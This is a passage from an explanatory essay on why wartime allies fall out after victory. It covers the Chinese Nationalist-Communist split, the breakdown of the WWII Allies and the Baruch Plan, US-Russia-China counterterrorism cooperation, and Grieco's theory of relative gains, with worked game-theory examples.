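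### Why full civil war waited until 1946

Lai calls the New Fourth Army incident of 1941 the last armed conflict between the two parties during the war with Japan. That is too strong if it counts every skirmish, but no clash on the same scale followed. Chiang ordered the New Fourth Army to disband, and the Communists rebuilt it outside his command. Nationalist troops blockaded Communist areas. Yet neither side renounced the alliance, and Benton calls the incident a severe crisis rather than a final break. If alliances break down as victory approaches, attacks between the two parties should have become more frequent after 1941, but they did not.

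The dates fit poorly with the explanation that the United States' entry into the war, in December 1941, led both parties to leave Japan to the Americans and save their strength for each other. The quiet between the two parties began eleven months before Pearl Harbor, and the Communists had turned to guerrilla war to preserve their forces years before that. After 1941 the Communists also expanded rather than simply waiting. They moved into the space left when Japan transferred some of its best units from China to the Pacific in 1942, and then when it broke the Nationalist armies in a major offensive in 1944. By the end of the war, Iwatani says, the Communists had 1.27 million soldiers and governed more than 100 million people.

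Chiang may have wanted to hold troops back, but he lost heavily in the 1944 offensive anyway. His losses don't settle what he intended, which would take other evidence. American entry into the war more clearly gave the two parties something new to compete for, American aid. *The Dixie Mission*, Bevin Alexander's chapter on the American mission to the Communists, describes Chiang's efforts to keep American weapons from them. The American diplomat John Paton Davies thought the Communists could quickly control most of China if they received as much aid as Chiang did.

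The quiet of 1941 has simpler explanations. The Communists were weak because Japanese troops were sweeping through their bases while the Nationalists blockaded them. Chiang's attack on an ally during an invasion had hurt him politically, outraging many Chinese and dismaying foreign observers. Japan was also still strong enough to make a second front dangerous for either party.

*Lost Chance for Peace* (Radchenko 2017) finds that on 4 August 1945 the Chinese Communist leaders still expected the war against Japan to last until at least the winter of 1946, after which they thought civil war would "inevitably" follow. Two days later the United States bombed Hiroshima. The Communist leader Zhou Enlai admitted that they'd had no idea the end would come so quickly. Because they had misjudged the date so badly, they had no chance to time an attack just before victory.

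The two parties acted within days once the end of the war was in sight. On 10 August 1945, before Japan's surrender was certain, Communist headquarters told its troops to disarm Japanese forces and occupy cities. The historian Victor Cheng describes what followed as a race to recover territory. The race did not lead straight to full-scale war, because Stalin had just signed a treaty with Chiang's government and pressed Mao to negotiate. By 22 August the Communists had dropped their plan to seize the big cities. Mao and Chiang then met in Chongqing for talks that lasted into October.

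Radchenko regards these talks as a real chance for peace, although Chiang had invited Mao mainly for publicity. Mao was prepared to divide the country, with the Communists controlling the north and the Nationalists dominant in the south. Chiang opposed division on principle and also thought he could win everything. By mid-1946 the two parties were fighting a full-scale civil war, which the Communists won in 1949.

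## The wartime allies and the division of a shared victory, 1941–1947

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union distrusted one another too, but unlike the two Chinese parties they kept their alliance until Germany and Japan had surrendered. They fell out over the future of the countries they had freed or conquered. Victory makes such quarrels more likely because the winners have something to divide, and a division they all accept at first may not satisfy whichever of them later becomes the strongest. Wolford called this the problem of shared victory in a 2017 article.

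### Why winners reopen the bargain

Suppose two victors, A and B, hold a conquered territory that will yield 10 a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining yield, and each side loses 5 in the fighting. This year they are equally strong, but from next year B would win 80% of the time.

1. Next year, 90 of the yield will remain. B could expect 0.8 × 90 − 5 = 67 from fighting, so it will accept nothing less, and A will keep at most 23.
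2. Peace is therefore worth at most 33 to A, even if B lets it have all of this year's 10.
3. Fighting this year is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 to A, so A attacks.

Both would do better by sharing the yield equally for all ten years, which is worth 50 to each. B would willingly promise this, but A knows that next year B could expect 67 from fighting and 45 from keeping its word. This is a commitment problem, meaning that B cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once it is strong enough to break it.

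Now suppose the defeated state is still strong and would exploit any fight between the victors, so that each victor would lose 30 in a fight. B could then expect only 42 from fighting next year, less than the 45 it gets by keeping the deal. B's promise becomes believable, so A no longer has a reason to strike first.

Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, reach both conclusions using a formal model in which the winners must also deter the loser together. They then examined 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815. In 12 of them, at least two members later went to war with each other. Shifts in power between former partners were associated with a higher risk of such wars, but only when the defeated side was not too powerful. Peace between former allies may therefore depend less on the enemy's defeat than on how much power the enemy retains.

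The study covers only 26 coalitions, so a few unusual cases could sway the result. It also counts wars, and the three main Allies of 1945 never went to war with one another. The model can help explain why they stopped trusting the settlement, but it wasn't built to predict the Cold War.

### Splitting a prize in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether allies quarrel over a prize when nothing else divides them. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) put 282 students in Munich into groups of three. Two allies competed against the third player for 450 tokens, and each side's chance of winning equalled its share of all the tokens spent. If the allies won, each voted to split the prize or fight for all of it, and one vote to fight was nearly always enough to start a fight. An equal split gave each ally 225 tokens, while players who cared only about money would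 expect 112.5 from fighting, so they should never have fought.

The allies fought each other after 24% of their victories. When the rules offered a split of 70% to one ally and 30% to the other, they fought after 54.5%. Each former ally spent 165 tokens on a fight on average, which left an average return of about 60, less than the 135 tokens in the smaller share. Allies who faced an unequal split also spent less against the outside player, presumably because they expected trouble after winning.

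Promises made beforehand did not help. In one version, the allies publicly declared their intentions before meeting the common enemy, and 89% of the declarations were for a peaceful split, but the allies still fought after about 25% of their victories. Players who had spent more than their ally against the enemy were more likely to vote for a fight, perhaps because they thought they had earned more.

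Having fought side by side didn't make allies gentler with each other in an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013). *Brothers in arms* compared former allies who had to fight over a prize with pairs of strangers. The working paper, with 240 students, found that former allies fought about as hard as strangers, while the published article found that they fought harder.

Governments have more reason for restraint than these students, who were anonymous and changed partners at random each round. *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out* (2012), a summary from the Max Planck Society, advises allies to agree before the conflict on how to divide the gains. The public declarations failed, which suggests that such an agreement needs enforcement.

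### Quarrels that began before Germany's defeat

American officials were thinking about the peace before the United States entered the war. Instructions for staff talks in January 1941, which Ke and colleagues cite, warned that postwar interests were "never absent from British minds". But suspicion was deeper between the Soviet Union and its two Western partners.

From 1941 Stalin wanted a second front, an Allied landing in France that would draw German troops away from the east. In June 1942 the American and Soviet governments announced that they agreed on the need for one that year, but the landing did not come until June 1944. By the official Russian count, about 8.7 million Soviet soldiers died in the war, against roughly 400,000 Americans. There were military reasons for the delay, but the Soviet leaders suspected their allies of leaving them to take the losses. Like the players who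 had spent more than their ally, they were unlikely to consider an equal division fair.

In October 1944 Winston Churchill tried to settle part of the division in advance by proposing percentages of influence to Stalin in Moscow, including 90% for the Soviet Union in Romania, 90% for Britain in Greece, and an even split in Yugoslavia and Hungary. Their foreign ministers then haggled over the figures. Stalin largely left Greece to the British when they fought the Greek Communists that December, and Churchill did little when Moscow imposed a government on Romania a few months later. The bargain held best where the favoured side had troops, so it may have mostly reflected what each could take anyway.

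At the Yalta conference in February 1945, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to broaden Poland's Soviet-backed government and hold free elections there. Soviet troops already controlled the country, so the Americans and British had no way to enforce the promise. By the time the leaders met at Potsdam in July, Washington and London had recognised a government that Communists dominated. The Communists rigged the elections, which were held in January 1947. In Poland, the commitment problem was already plain at Yalta, before Germany had surrendered.

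The Western Allies, for their part, kept the atomic bomb project secret from Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviets about the project and open talks on controlling the bomb. Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. American officials had begun to discover Soviet atomic espionage in 1943. At Potsdam, Harry Truman, who had become president in April 1945, still avoided telling Stalin clearly about the bomb.

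These quarrels did not lead to an early break. The two sides' armies could not easily attack each other with Germany between them, and both governments still needed help. Stalin kept the promise he had made at Yalta to join the war against Japan three months after Germany's surrender.

### After the victory

After Germany surrendered, the Allies had much less to lose by quarrelling. In May 1945 Truman abruptly cut lend-lease, the American programme of wartime supplies, and this may have hardened Soviet attitudes. Disputes over Romania, Germany and Iran followed. In early 1946 Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed deadline, and Churchill, by then out of office, spoke of an "iron curtain" across Europe.

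Germany was no longer enough of a threat to hold the Allies together. Its occupied territory had become the most valuable thing they had to divide, and each side feared that the other would rebuild it as an ally. The military balance was also shifting in both directions. American forces were going home while a large Soviet army remained in Europe, but only the United States had the atomic bomb.

In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer afford to support the Greek government against Communist rebels. On 12 March Truman asked Congress for $400 million for Greece and Turkey and declared that the United States should support free peoples against attempts to subdue them, a policy that became known as the Truman Doctrine. By then the wartime partners openly treated each other as rivals, although no single event marks the end of their cooperation.

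### The Baruch Plan

During this breakdown the former allies also discussed giving up the atomic bomb. In December 1945 Stalin accepted a United Nations commission to study the control of atomic energy. Early the next year a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drew up a plan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants did much of the work. They thought inspections alone could never verify compliance well enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving states to pursue peaceful uses. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed.

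Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, treats enforcement as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe consider his version more hawkish in other ways too, because it began with a survey of Soviet resources and left most mining to private companies.

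Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a very different one.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up near the end | Their owner destroys them within three months |
| Verification | An authority runs dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
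| Punishment | Swift penalties, with no veto | Each country's own laws |

Soviet officials objected most to the order of the stages. They would have to reveal their laboratories and uranium while the Americans went on making bombs. If the talks then failed, the Americans would know where to strike. They also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority, and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in his country.

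Moscow did adjust its position. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Within weeks Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of December the commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the proposals from taking effect.

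### Why the plan failed

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the failure had several causes, and fewer would have been enough. One was a commitment problem. The Americans asked the Soviet Union to give up its secrets in return for a promise to disarm later that nobody could force them to keep. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected at the time that Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan required it to show both at once. Under Gromyko's terms the Americans would have taken the risk, since they would have destroyed their bombs before they could be sure that nobody else was building any.

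Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet military sites, so a better schedule of stages might not have been enough.

Neither government is likely to have wanted an agreement on terms the other could accept. American officials expected to need the bomb to defend Europe with a smaller army, and many thought their monopoly would last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Holloway thinks Stalin used the talks partly to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb. He said this forty years later, but his recollection is consistent with the cables and the pace of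 the Soviet programme.

Historians disagree more about American sincerity. Zaidi and Dafoe, who study the episode for lessons about governing AI, accept that the consultants behind the original plan believed in it, but the historian Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch meant his version as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that they know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

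Nuclear war might have replaced Germany as the common threat, but Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb much, and few American officials looked more than ten years ahead. Public alarm was also fading. A week after Baruch's speech, The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, already referred to "the first shock of horror of ten months ago" and to the task of keeping the question before the public. Agreements to limit nuclear weapons came later, once each side had reason to fear the other's arsenal.

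In the example of the two victors, the partner that expects to lose its advantage attacks first, but the United States never attacked during its atomic monopoly. Its officials underestimated how soon the shift would come, and the public was tired of war. Wolford and Masumura (2025), in *Shifting power, interstate war, and domestic politics*, suggest another possible obstacle, which is that a government that fights to prevent a rival's rise cannot easily prove to its own people how large the danger would have been. Japan's leaders faced riots after beating Russia in 1905 because many Japanese thought the peace terms were too poor a reward.

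### Other explanations of the Cold War

Ideology alone cannot explain why the alliance lasted until victory and then broke down, because the two sides' ideologies were just as incompatible in 1942. Many accounts of the Cold War start from ideology, and it helps explain why each side distrusted the other's plans for occupied countries. Soviet leaders expected conflict between capitalism and communism, while American leaders saw one-party rule as a threat to freedom everywhere.

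A security explanation fits the timing better. Germany had invaded Russia twice in thirty years, both times through Polish lands, and Stalin wanted a government in Warsaw that he could control. Western leaders saw Soviet control of Poland as preparation for further expansion. Each side's defences then gave the other a new reason to be afraid, and there was no longer a common enemy to make them put the dispute aside. This explanation is compatible with the commitment problem, since neither side could credibly promise never to attack from its new position.

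Misperception made matters worse. When the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York in October 1946, his friendly remarks led American officials to expect a mild speech, but he attacked the Baruch Plan and Baruch himself. In Greece, the rebels received most of their foreign help from Yugoslavia and other Communist neighbours, and Stalin was much less committed to them than many in Washington assumed. Misperception explains the failure of atomic control less well, because Moscow and Washington each had good grounds for doubting that the other would give up the bomb.

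Historians who emphasise misperception or personality have more reason to think that different leaders could have preserved some cooperation. Roosevelt's death in April 1945 is the usual example, but Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. They would still have had to decide whether to withdraw from Poland and whether to trust an American promise to give up the bomb.

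## A shared enemy defined differently: counterterrorism after 2001

The Allies of 1941 agreed on who the enemy was. After al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, the American, Russian and Chinese governments all said they were fighting terrorism, but each had different people in mind. A government in that position may end up helping to fight someone else's enemy, or find that its partner shelters people it considers dangerous. It then gains less from cooperating, even if the danger has not diminished.

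Suppose that in the repeated game the danger is as great as before, but the partners define the enemy differently, and R, the reward for cooperating, falls from 3 to 0 as a result. The threshold for w then rises from 0.2 to (5 − 0)/(5 + 5), or 0.5, the same threshold as after the threat receded. An observer who saw only that cooperation had ended could not tell which of the two changes had caused it.

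The United States and Russia disagreed mainly about which groups counted as terrorist, rather than about the legal definition of terrorism. Beebe (2021), in *Russia's Impact on US National Interests*, notes that members of the United Nations have failed for years to agree on a definition, because some want to exempt violence for national liberation. But American and Russian law both describe terrorism as violence meant to influence a government or frighten a population.

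### Russia's support in 2001

Beebe, who once directed the CIA's analysis of Russia, writes that Vladimir Putin called George W. Bush two days before the attacks to warn that something "long in preparation" was coming out of Afghanistan. Putin was also the first foreign leader to phone Bush afterwards. He then promised logistical, intelligence and diplomatic support for the American campaign in Afghanistan, against the advice of nearly all his senior officials.

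Russia was fighting its own war against separatists in Chechnya, a mostly Muslim republic in the North Caucasus, and bombs had destroyed apartment buildings in Russian cities in September 1999. According to Notte, the Kremlin recalled those bombings when it explained its support for Washington, and presented the Afghan campaign as part of its own effort to contain Islamic extremism. Since 1998 Russian officials had been trying to persuade the Americans that Chechen fighters had links to al-Qaeda, but American officials had suspected them of exaggerating.

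*The Global War on Chechnya* (Kolbe 2021) takes its title from a colleague's joke that the Americans wanted Russia to join the Global War on Terror, while the Russians wanted the Americans to join a global war on Chechnya. According to Kolbe, Russia provided intelligence, let American forces cross its territory and airspace, and accepted American bases in Central Asia. In return it hoped for higher status, more deference to its interests, and intelligence for its own war in Chechnya.

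The bases mattered most. American forces used Karshi-Khanabad in Uzbekistan and Manas in Kyrgyzstan to supply landlocked Afghanistan. A transport plane could fly from Germany through Central Asia to the Bagram base in 13 hours, while other routes took two or three days.

Beebe and Kolbe disagree about how useful Russian intelligence was to the United States. Beebe thinks it helped significantly against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, the Afghan rulers who sheltered the group. Kolbe says that Britain, Jordan and even Libya provided far more useful information than Russia did. He argues that the Russians could not help find Osama bin Laden and the Americans could not help in Chechnya, because neither had good sources on what the other most wanted to know. If Kolbe is right, the exchange would have disappointed both governments even if they had agreed on the enemy.

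### Chechnya, Iraq and the bases

The Russian government saw terrorism and separatism as one danger. Putin said in 2004 that Islamic radicals hoped "to tear off a big chunk" of Russia. American officials, who did not fear losing territory, distinguished Chechen separatists who did not attack civilians from terrorists who did. They also thought Russian brutality in Chechnya was creating more extremists.

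These differences affected everyday dealings. Western countries gave asylum to Chechen opposition figures, and some private American organisations supported the rebellion. Russian officials asked how Americans would feel if Russia let al-Qaeda members live and raise money there. The Americans came to suspect that Russia was using the exchange mainly to make its case about Chechnya. A separate problem was that the Americans sent long analytical reports, which the Russians found almost worthless because they wanted leads they could act on.

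Other quarrels began at the same time. Russia disliked the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It believed the CIA had organised the "colour revolutions", the popular uprisings that toppled governments in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004, and that Russia was the final target. It also suspected the Americans of arming Chechen fighters in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge. The Americans believed Russia was helping Saddam Hussein and Iran's nuclear programme.

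Russia now saw the Central Asian bases as a threat. Uzbekistan expelled the Americans from Karshi-Khanabad in 2005, and Kyrgyzstan ended their use of Manas in 2014. Kolbe attributes both decisions to Russian pressure. Uzbekistan also had its own reason, because Washington had criticised its government for shooting protesters in the city of Andijan in May 2005.

### China and the East Turkestan Islamic Movement

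China offered and risked less than Russia. In *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation*, a study for the US Congress, Kan (2010) records that China voted for Security Council Resolution 1368 against terrorism on 12 September 2001 and for Resolution 1373 on 28 September. China also shared some intelligence and let the FBI open an office at the American embassy. But its leader, Jiang Zemin, wanted conclusive evidence and specific targets before any military action, and Chinese troops never joined the campaign.

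Beijing's main concern was Xinjiang, its northwestern region, where many Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, resented Chinese rule. It blamed violence there on "East Turkistan" terrorists. In December 2001, after talks in Beijing, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, Francis Taylor, said that the United States did not agree. Eight months later Washington declared one group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a terrorist organisation and froze its assets. It also joined China in asking the United Nations to list the group, and in 2004 added it to the Terrorist Exclusion List, which bars foreigners with ties to listed groups from entering the United States.

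American officials denied that the listing was a concession, saying they had evidence that ETIM had links to al-Qaeda and had attacked civilians. Others had doubts. Kan notes that no group of that name had claimed responsibility for any of the violence in Xinjiang in the 1990s, and the earliest mention of it she found dates from 2000. In 2009 an American appeals court ruled that the government had not presented enough evidence of ties to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Two months later, however, the US Treasury named ETIM's leader, Abdul Haq, as a terrorist and said he had sat on al-Qaeda's leadership council as of 2005. The group probably existed, but it is much less certain that it was the threat Beijing described.

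After 2002 the United States refused to list any other Uyghur organisation. In December 2003 China listed four Uyghur organisations, including the World Uyghur Youth Congress, which soon merged into the World Uyghur Congress. That congress held its general assembly in the US Capitol's visitor centre in May 2009, and six members of Congress spoke there. The American military also captured 22 Uyghurs and held them at Guantánamo Bay. It let Chinese interrogators question some of them in 2002, by Kan's account, but would not hand them over to China. By July 2010 Albania, Bermuda, Palau and Switzerland had taken in 17. China accused the Americans of "double standards".

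In 2020 the American government also dropped ETIM from the exclusion list, saying there was "no credible evidence" that the group still existed, according to DW's *US removes China-condemned group from terror list* (2020). Beijing condemned the decision, because it regularly cited ETIM to justify its crackdown in Xinjiang. Radio Free Asia's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China's Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown* emphasised that the order would make this harder. Washington may have removed the group because it seemed inactive, and done so then because of the quarrel over Xinjiang.

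### Why the cooperation ended

The order of events is evidence against a receding threat as the main cause of the partnership's decline. Kolbe says Russian intelligence sharing fell sharply after the Taliban lost Kabul in November 2001. Russia may have lost interest once the danger to its south had lessened, but it continued to suffer hostage-takings and bombings of planes and trains in the early 2000s. Terrorism still filled the first ten of 25 pages in the American intelligence director's annual threat briefing in 2006, and it fell to third place only by 2019, when the partnership had been in decline for more than a decade.

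After Islamic State, or ISIS, seized territory in Syria and Iraq, the United States and Russia both announced operations against it. Several thousand Russians went to fight for the group, compared with a few dozen Americans. Although the threat had grown, the two governments could not agree to fight ISIS together because they disagreed about its causes. American officials blamed the brutality of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and wanted him gone. Moscow blamed Western efforts to overthrow governments and wanted to defeat ISIS by strengthening Assad. It also counted some groups that the United States reportedly supported among the enemy.

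The effect of defining the enemy differently is harder to separate from the effects of other disputes. The two governments sometimes agreed on an enemy. Washington listed the Caucasus Emirate, an al-Qaeda-linked group that had attacked Russian civilians, and the two presidents issued a joint statement, which the Investigative Project on Terrorism, an American advocacy group, called a new level of cooperation. In April 2013, two brothers of Chechen background bombed the Boston Marathon, and both governments spoke of working more closely. By December, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) found, other disputes had largely pushed the subject aside. Agreeing on an enemy did not restore the partnership, so differing definitions cannot be the whole explanation.

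The two causes probably worked in sequence for Russia. Because Moscow and Washington defined the enemy differently, neither gained much from the early exchange, so neither had a strong reason to protect it when they quarrelled over Iraq and the colour revolutions. The quarrels then kept the exchange from recovering. Some of them were also disputes about the enemy, since Moscow regarded uprisings against governments friendly to it as a danger and Washington often welcomed them.

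The United States had less cooperation to lose with China. Kan thinks the cooperation steadied relations without transforming them. China's defence policy papers criticised the United States by name in 2000, 2004 and 2006, but not in 2002. From 2005 American officials worried more about how much help China was giving, and from 2007 about Chinese-made weapons in Afghanistan. The two governments disagreed over the Uyghurs from the start, which limited what either would do.

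### Warnings that outlasted the break

American and Soviet intelligence services had exchanged warnings before either government spoke of a war on terrorism. In 1983 the CIA and the KGB opened a secret channel, code-named Gavrilov, while they were on opposite sides of the war in Afghanistan. Officials of both services later described it as useful. In 2011 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) warned the Americans about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother in 2013. The governments still dispute whether American investigators failed to follow up or the Russians told them too little.

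In December 2017 a CIA warning helped the FSB arrest an ISIS cell that planned to bomb the Kazan Cathedral in St Petersburg. Putin telephoned Donald Trump to thank him. The Kremlin said the information had been enough to find the suspects, and promised that Russia would warn the United States of any threats it discovered, according to MPR News' *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings* (2017). Relations between the two countries were poor at the time, and American investigators were looking into Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election.

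Another warning, in March 2024, went much worse. On 7 March the American embassy in Moscow announced that extremists had "imminent plans to target large gatherings", including concerts, and told Americans to avoid large events for 48 hours, VOA reported. American officials had already warned the Russian government privately. Some of them later told the Washington Post that they had named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow, as a possible target. The White House confirmed only that it had passed on information about a planned attack in Moscow.

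At first the FSB seems to have taken the American warning seriously. According to Newsweek's *Putin Faces Fresh Embarrassment Over Terror Failure*, the agency announced the day after receiving it that it had stopped an ISIS attack on a Moscow synagogue. But on 19 March Putin called the Western warnings "outright blackmail" and an attempt to destabilise Russia. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, and an ISIS affiliate claimed responsibility. The Russian state news agency TASS said the American information had been too "general". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) argues that the Kremlin treated the warning as proof of American involvement.

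The war in Ukraine probably explains much of the change since 2017, because Putin was now fighting an army that the United States supplied. It is less clear that his scorn led to deaths. The attack came well after the 48 hours covered by the public alert, and *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024) reports that Russia's own services had also recognised the danger from the ISIS affiliate.

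Despite this, the channel stayed open. On 31 October 2026 the American embassy warned of a possible mass-casualty attack at Tsaritsyno, a palace and park in Moscow. The next day the FSB thanked the Americans and said it had detained a teenager. IBTimes UK's *Russia's FSB Thanks US Over Alleged Moscow Park Plot* notes that the allegations against him are unproven. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called such warnings "standard work for intelligence services", according to *Lavrov Calls US Sharing Information on Possible Terror Attack 'Normal Intelligence Work'* (2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

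A warning requires much less of two governments than a partnership does. They needn't agree on who counts as a terrorist in Chechnya or Syria, only that nobody should bomb a cathedral. Sending a warning also takes little effort, although it can reveal how the sender got the information. A government gains little by keeping quiet while a rival's civilians die. The recipient can use a warning immediately, so it doesn't have to rely on the sender's promises for years, as Russia had to when it accepted American bases near its borders.

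Reciprocity may matter less than the Russian statements suggest. Asiedu and Jacobson (2024) explain in *US warning Russia about a terror attack* that American policy is to warn other countries, even adversaries, of such attacks. This "duty to warn" does not depend on getting anything in return. The public record can't show how evenly the two sides have exchanged warnings because, as Beebe points out, intelligence services usually keep their successes secret while their failures become public.

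The FBI has recently found subjects other than terrorism to work on with a rival, China. TSN's *ФБР створило небезпечний прецедент*, a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report from August 2026, lists four joint working groups with the Chinese police, on online fraud, violent crimes against children, drugs and international fugitives.

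## Relative gains: when a partner's profit becomes a worry

A warning about a bomb plot gives neither government a lasting advantage over the other, but many deals between rivals do, because one side profits more. A state's absolute gain is what it gets from a deal compared with having no deal, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with its partner. A government that looks only at absolute gains accepts any deal that leaves it better off, whereas one that worries about relative gains may refuse such a deal because its rival would profit more. That government may sign anyway if a common enemy is near, because it needs the partner.

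### Putting a price on the gap

The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this worry as a formula, which appears in Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his work:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds each unit of the gap between them. U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that gap. Without a deal, U is zero.

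Suppose a deal gives A 2 and B 6. Cooperating also protects both from a common enemy, which is worth E to each.

1. A gains 2 + E and B gains 6 + E.
2. The gap is still 4, because both value the protection equally.
3. The deal is worth 2 + E − 4k to A, so A accepts only if k is below (2 + E)/4.

If the protection, E, is worth 10, A accepts as long as its k is below 3. Once the enemy has gone, E is 0 and the limit on k falls to 0.5. If A's k is 1, the deal was worth 8 to A while the enemy was near and is worth −2 now, so A leaves even though the terms are the same.

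The protection may also have been worth more to A than to B. If A lived closer to the enemy and valued protection at 14 while B valued it at 10, each would have gained 16 in total. The enemy's defeat would then reveal a gap of 4 that neither partner had reason to notice before.

A's k may also rise. By Knowt's account, Grieco expected k to be lower among long-term allies facing a common enemy, and higher for a state in relative decline or when a partner could easily turn its gains into military strength. If A's k is 0.4, the deal is still worth 0.4 to A after the enemy has gone, so A stays. If k then rises to 1, A leaves, although the loss of protection alone would not have made it leave.

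B can sometimes keep A in the deal by sharing some of its profit. If B hands over 1 of its 6, the gap shrinks to 2, and the deal is now worth 1 to a partner with a k of 1. An equal split of 4 each would be worth 4 to A whatever its k. Grieco's example was the European Monetary System, which tied European currencies together around the German mark and offered Ireland and Italy subsidies to join. Concern for relative gains therefore doesn't rule out cooperation between two states, but the more they care about the gap, the closer to equal the split has to be. An equal split is harder to reach when they are sharing something they can't easily divide or hand back, such as military knowledge.

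### Grieco's case and the trade codes

Robert Keohane, Robert Axelrod and other neoliberal institutionalists thought cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation between states, and that repeated dealings and international institutions could reduce it. Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood how anarchy, the absence of a world government, discourages states from cooperating. In Knowt's summary of his view, states lack a protector as well as a judge. A state that nobody will rescue has to ask whether a partner that gains more could one day use that advantage against it.

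Grieco (2018), in *Cooperation among Nations* (first published in 1990), calls such states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they mainly want to avoid falling behind. The formula fits this description imperfectly because it also makes a state value being ahead, so B would value the deal at 6 + 4k.

Grieco tested his argument on the Tokyo Round, the trade talks of 1973 to 1979, which produced six codes on non-tariff barriers. These are obstacles to imports other than border taxes, such as product standards. He studied how the United States and the European Community carried out the codes in the 1980s. According to Knowt, the codes on customs valuation and import licensing worked well. The codes on technical standards, government purchasing and anti-dumping duties, which are taxes on imports sold at unfairly low prices, worked only partly. The rules on subsidies hardly worked at all.

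Grieco argues that the Europeans cooperated where they were satisfied with their share and resisted where they expected the Americans to gain more. For example, they would not extend the purchasing code to state-owned companies. The United States had fewer such companies, so the Americans would have gained access to many new contracts and offered few in return.

Knowt reports that the institutionalists' explanations did less well. Institutionalists would expect frequent meetings to help, but the committees on subsidies and government purchasing were the most active and among the least effective. They would also expect small groups to cooperate more easily, yet the purchasing code had the fewest members and only mixed success. The subsidies code had as many advanced democracies as the customs valuation code and still failed.

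Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Committees may meet often because their members are quarrelling. On subsidies, the Europeans expected American gains to reduce their own farmers' incomes and foreign earnings, an absolute loss that even a government with a k of zero would have refused. The Community also received more contracts and information than it gave under the codes it resisted, according to Knowt. If so, the gap it feared lay in the future, and it may have been holding out for better terms.

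The anti-dumping code offers a clearer example. Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked an agreement to close a loophole because it would have let the Americans and Europeans keep pricing systems that other countries could no longer adopt. They preferred weak rules for everyone to unequal ones. Even here, the agreement would have taken away an option of their own, so envy of the larger powers was not their only possible motive.

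The countries in these disputes also did not expect to fight one another. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline*, an article in International Journal, notes that the debate over relative gains focused on economics, with the European Union as its main testing ground. The American and European governments were military allies against the Soviet Union when they argued over the codes. If Grieco is right about their motives, a common enemy reduces concern about relative gains but does not remove it.

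Keohane and Martin (1995) called relative gains a "muddled question" and defended institutions as a way to provide information and make commitments more credible. That information could show each partner how the gains were being divided. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, criticises both realists and defenders of institutions for leaving their mechanisms vague. It objects that realists such as Grieco use anarchy, which is always present, to explain why states cooperate only some of the time.

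### Why the number of rivals matters

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed with Grieco that when only two states count, concern for relative gains impedes cooperation and can turn their dealings into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier repeated game, for example, a partner that defects alone after the threat has receded gains 5 while the other loses 6. If the defector's k is 0.2, the gap of 11 raises the value of defecting from 5 to 7.2, and the lowest w that sustains cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.68.

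Snidal showed that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. To see why, suppose several equally strong states all worry about one another, and A compares its gain with the average gain of the others. A and B make the same deal as before, without a common threat, and the remaining states gain nothing.

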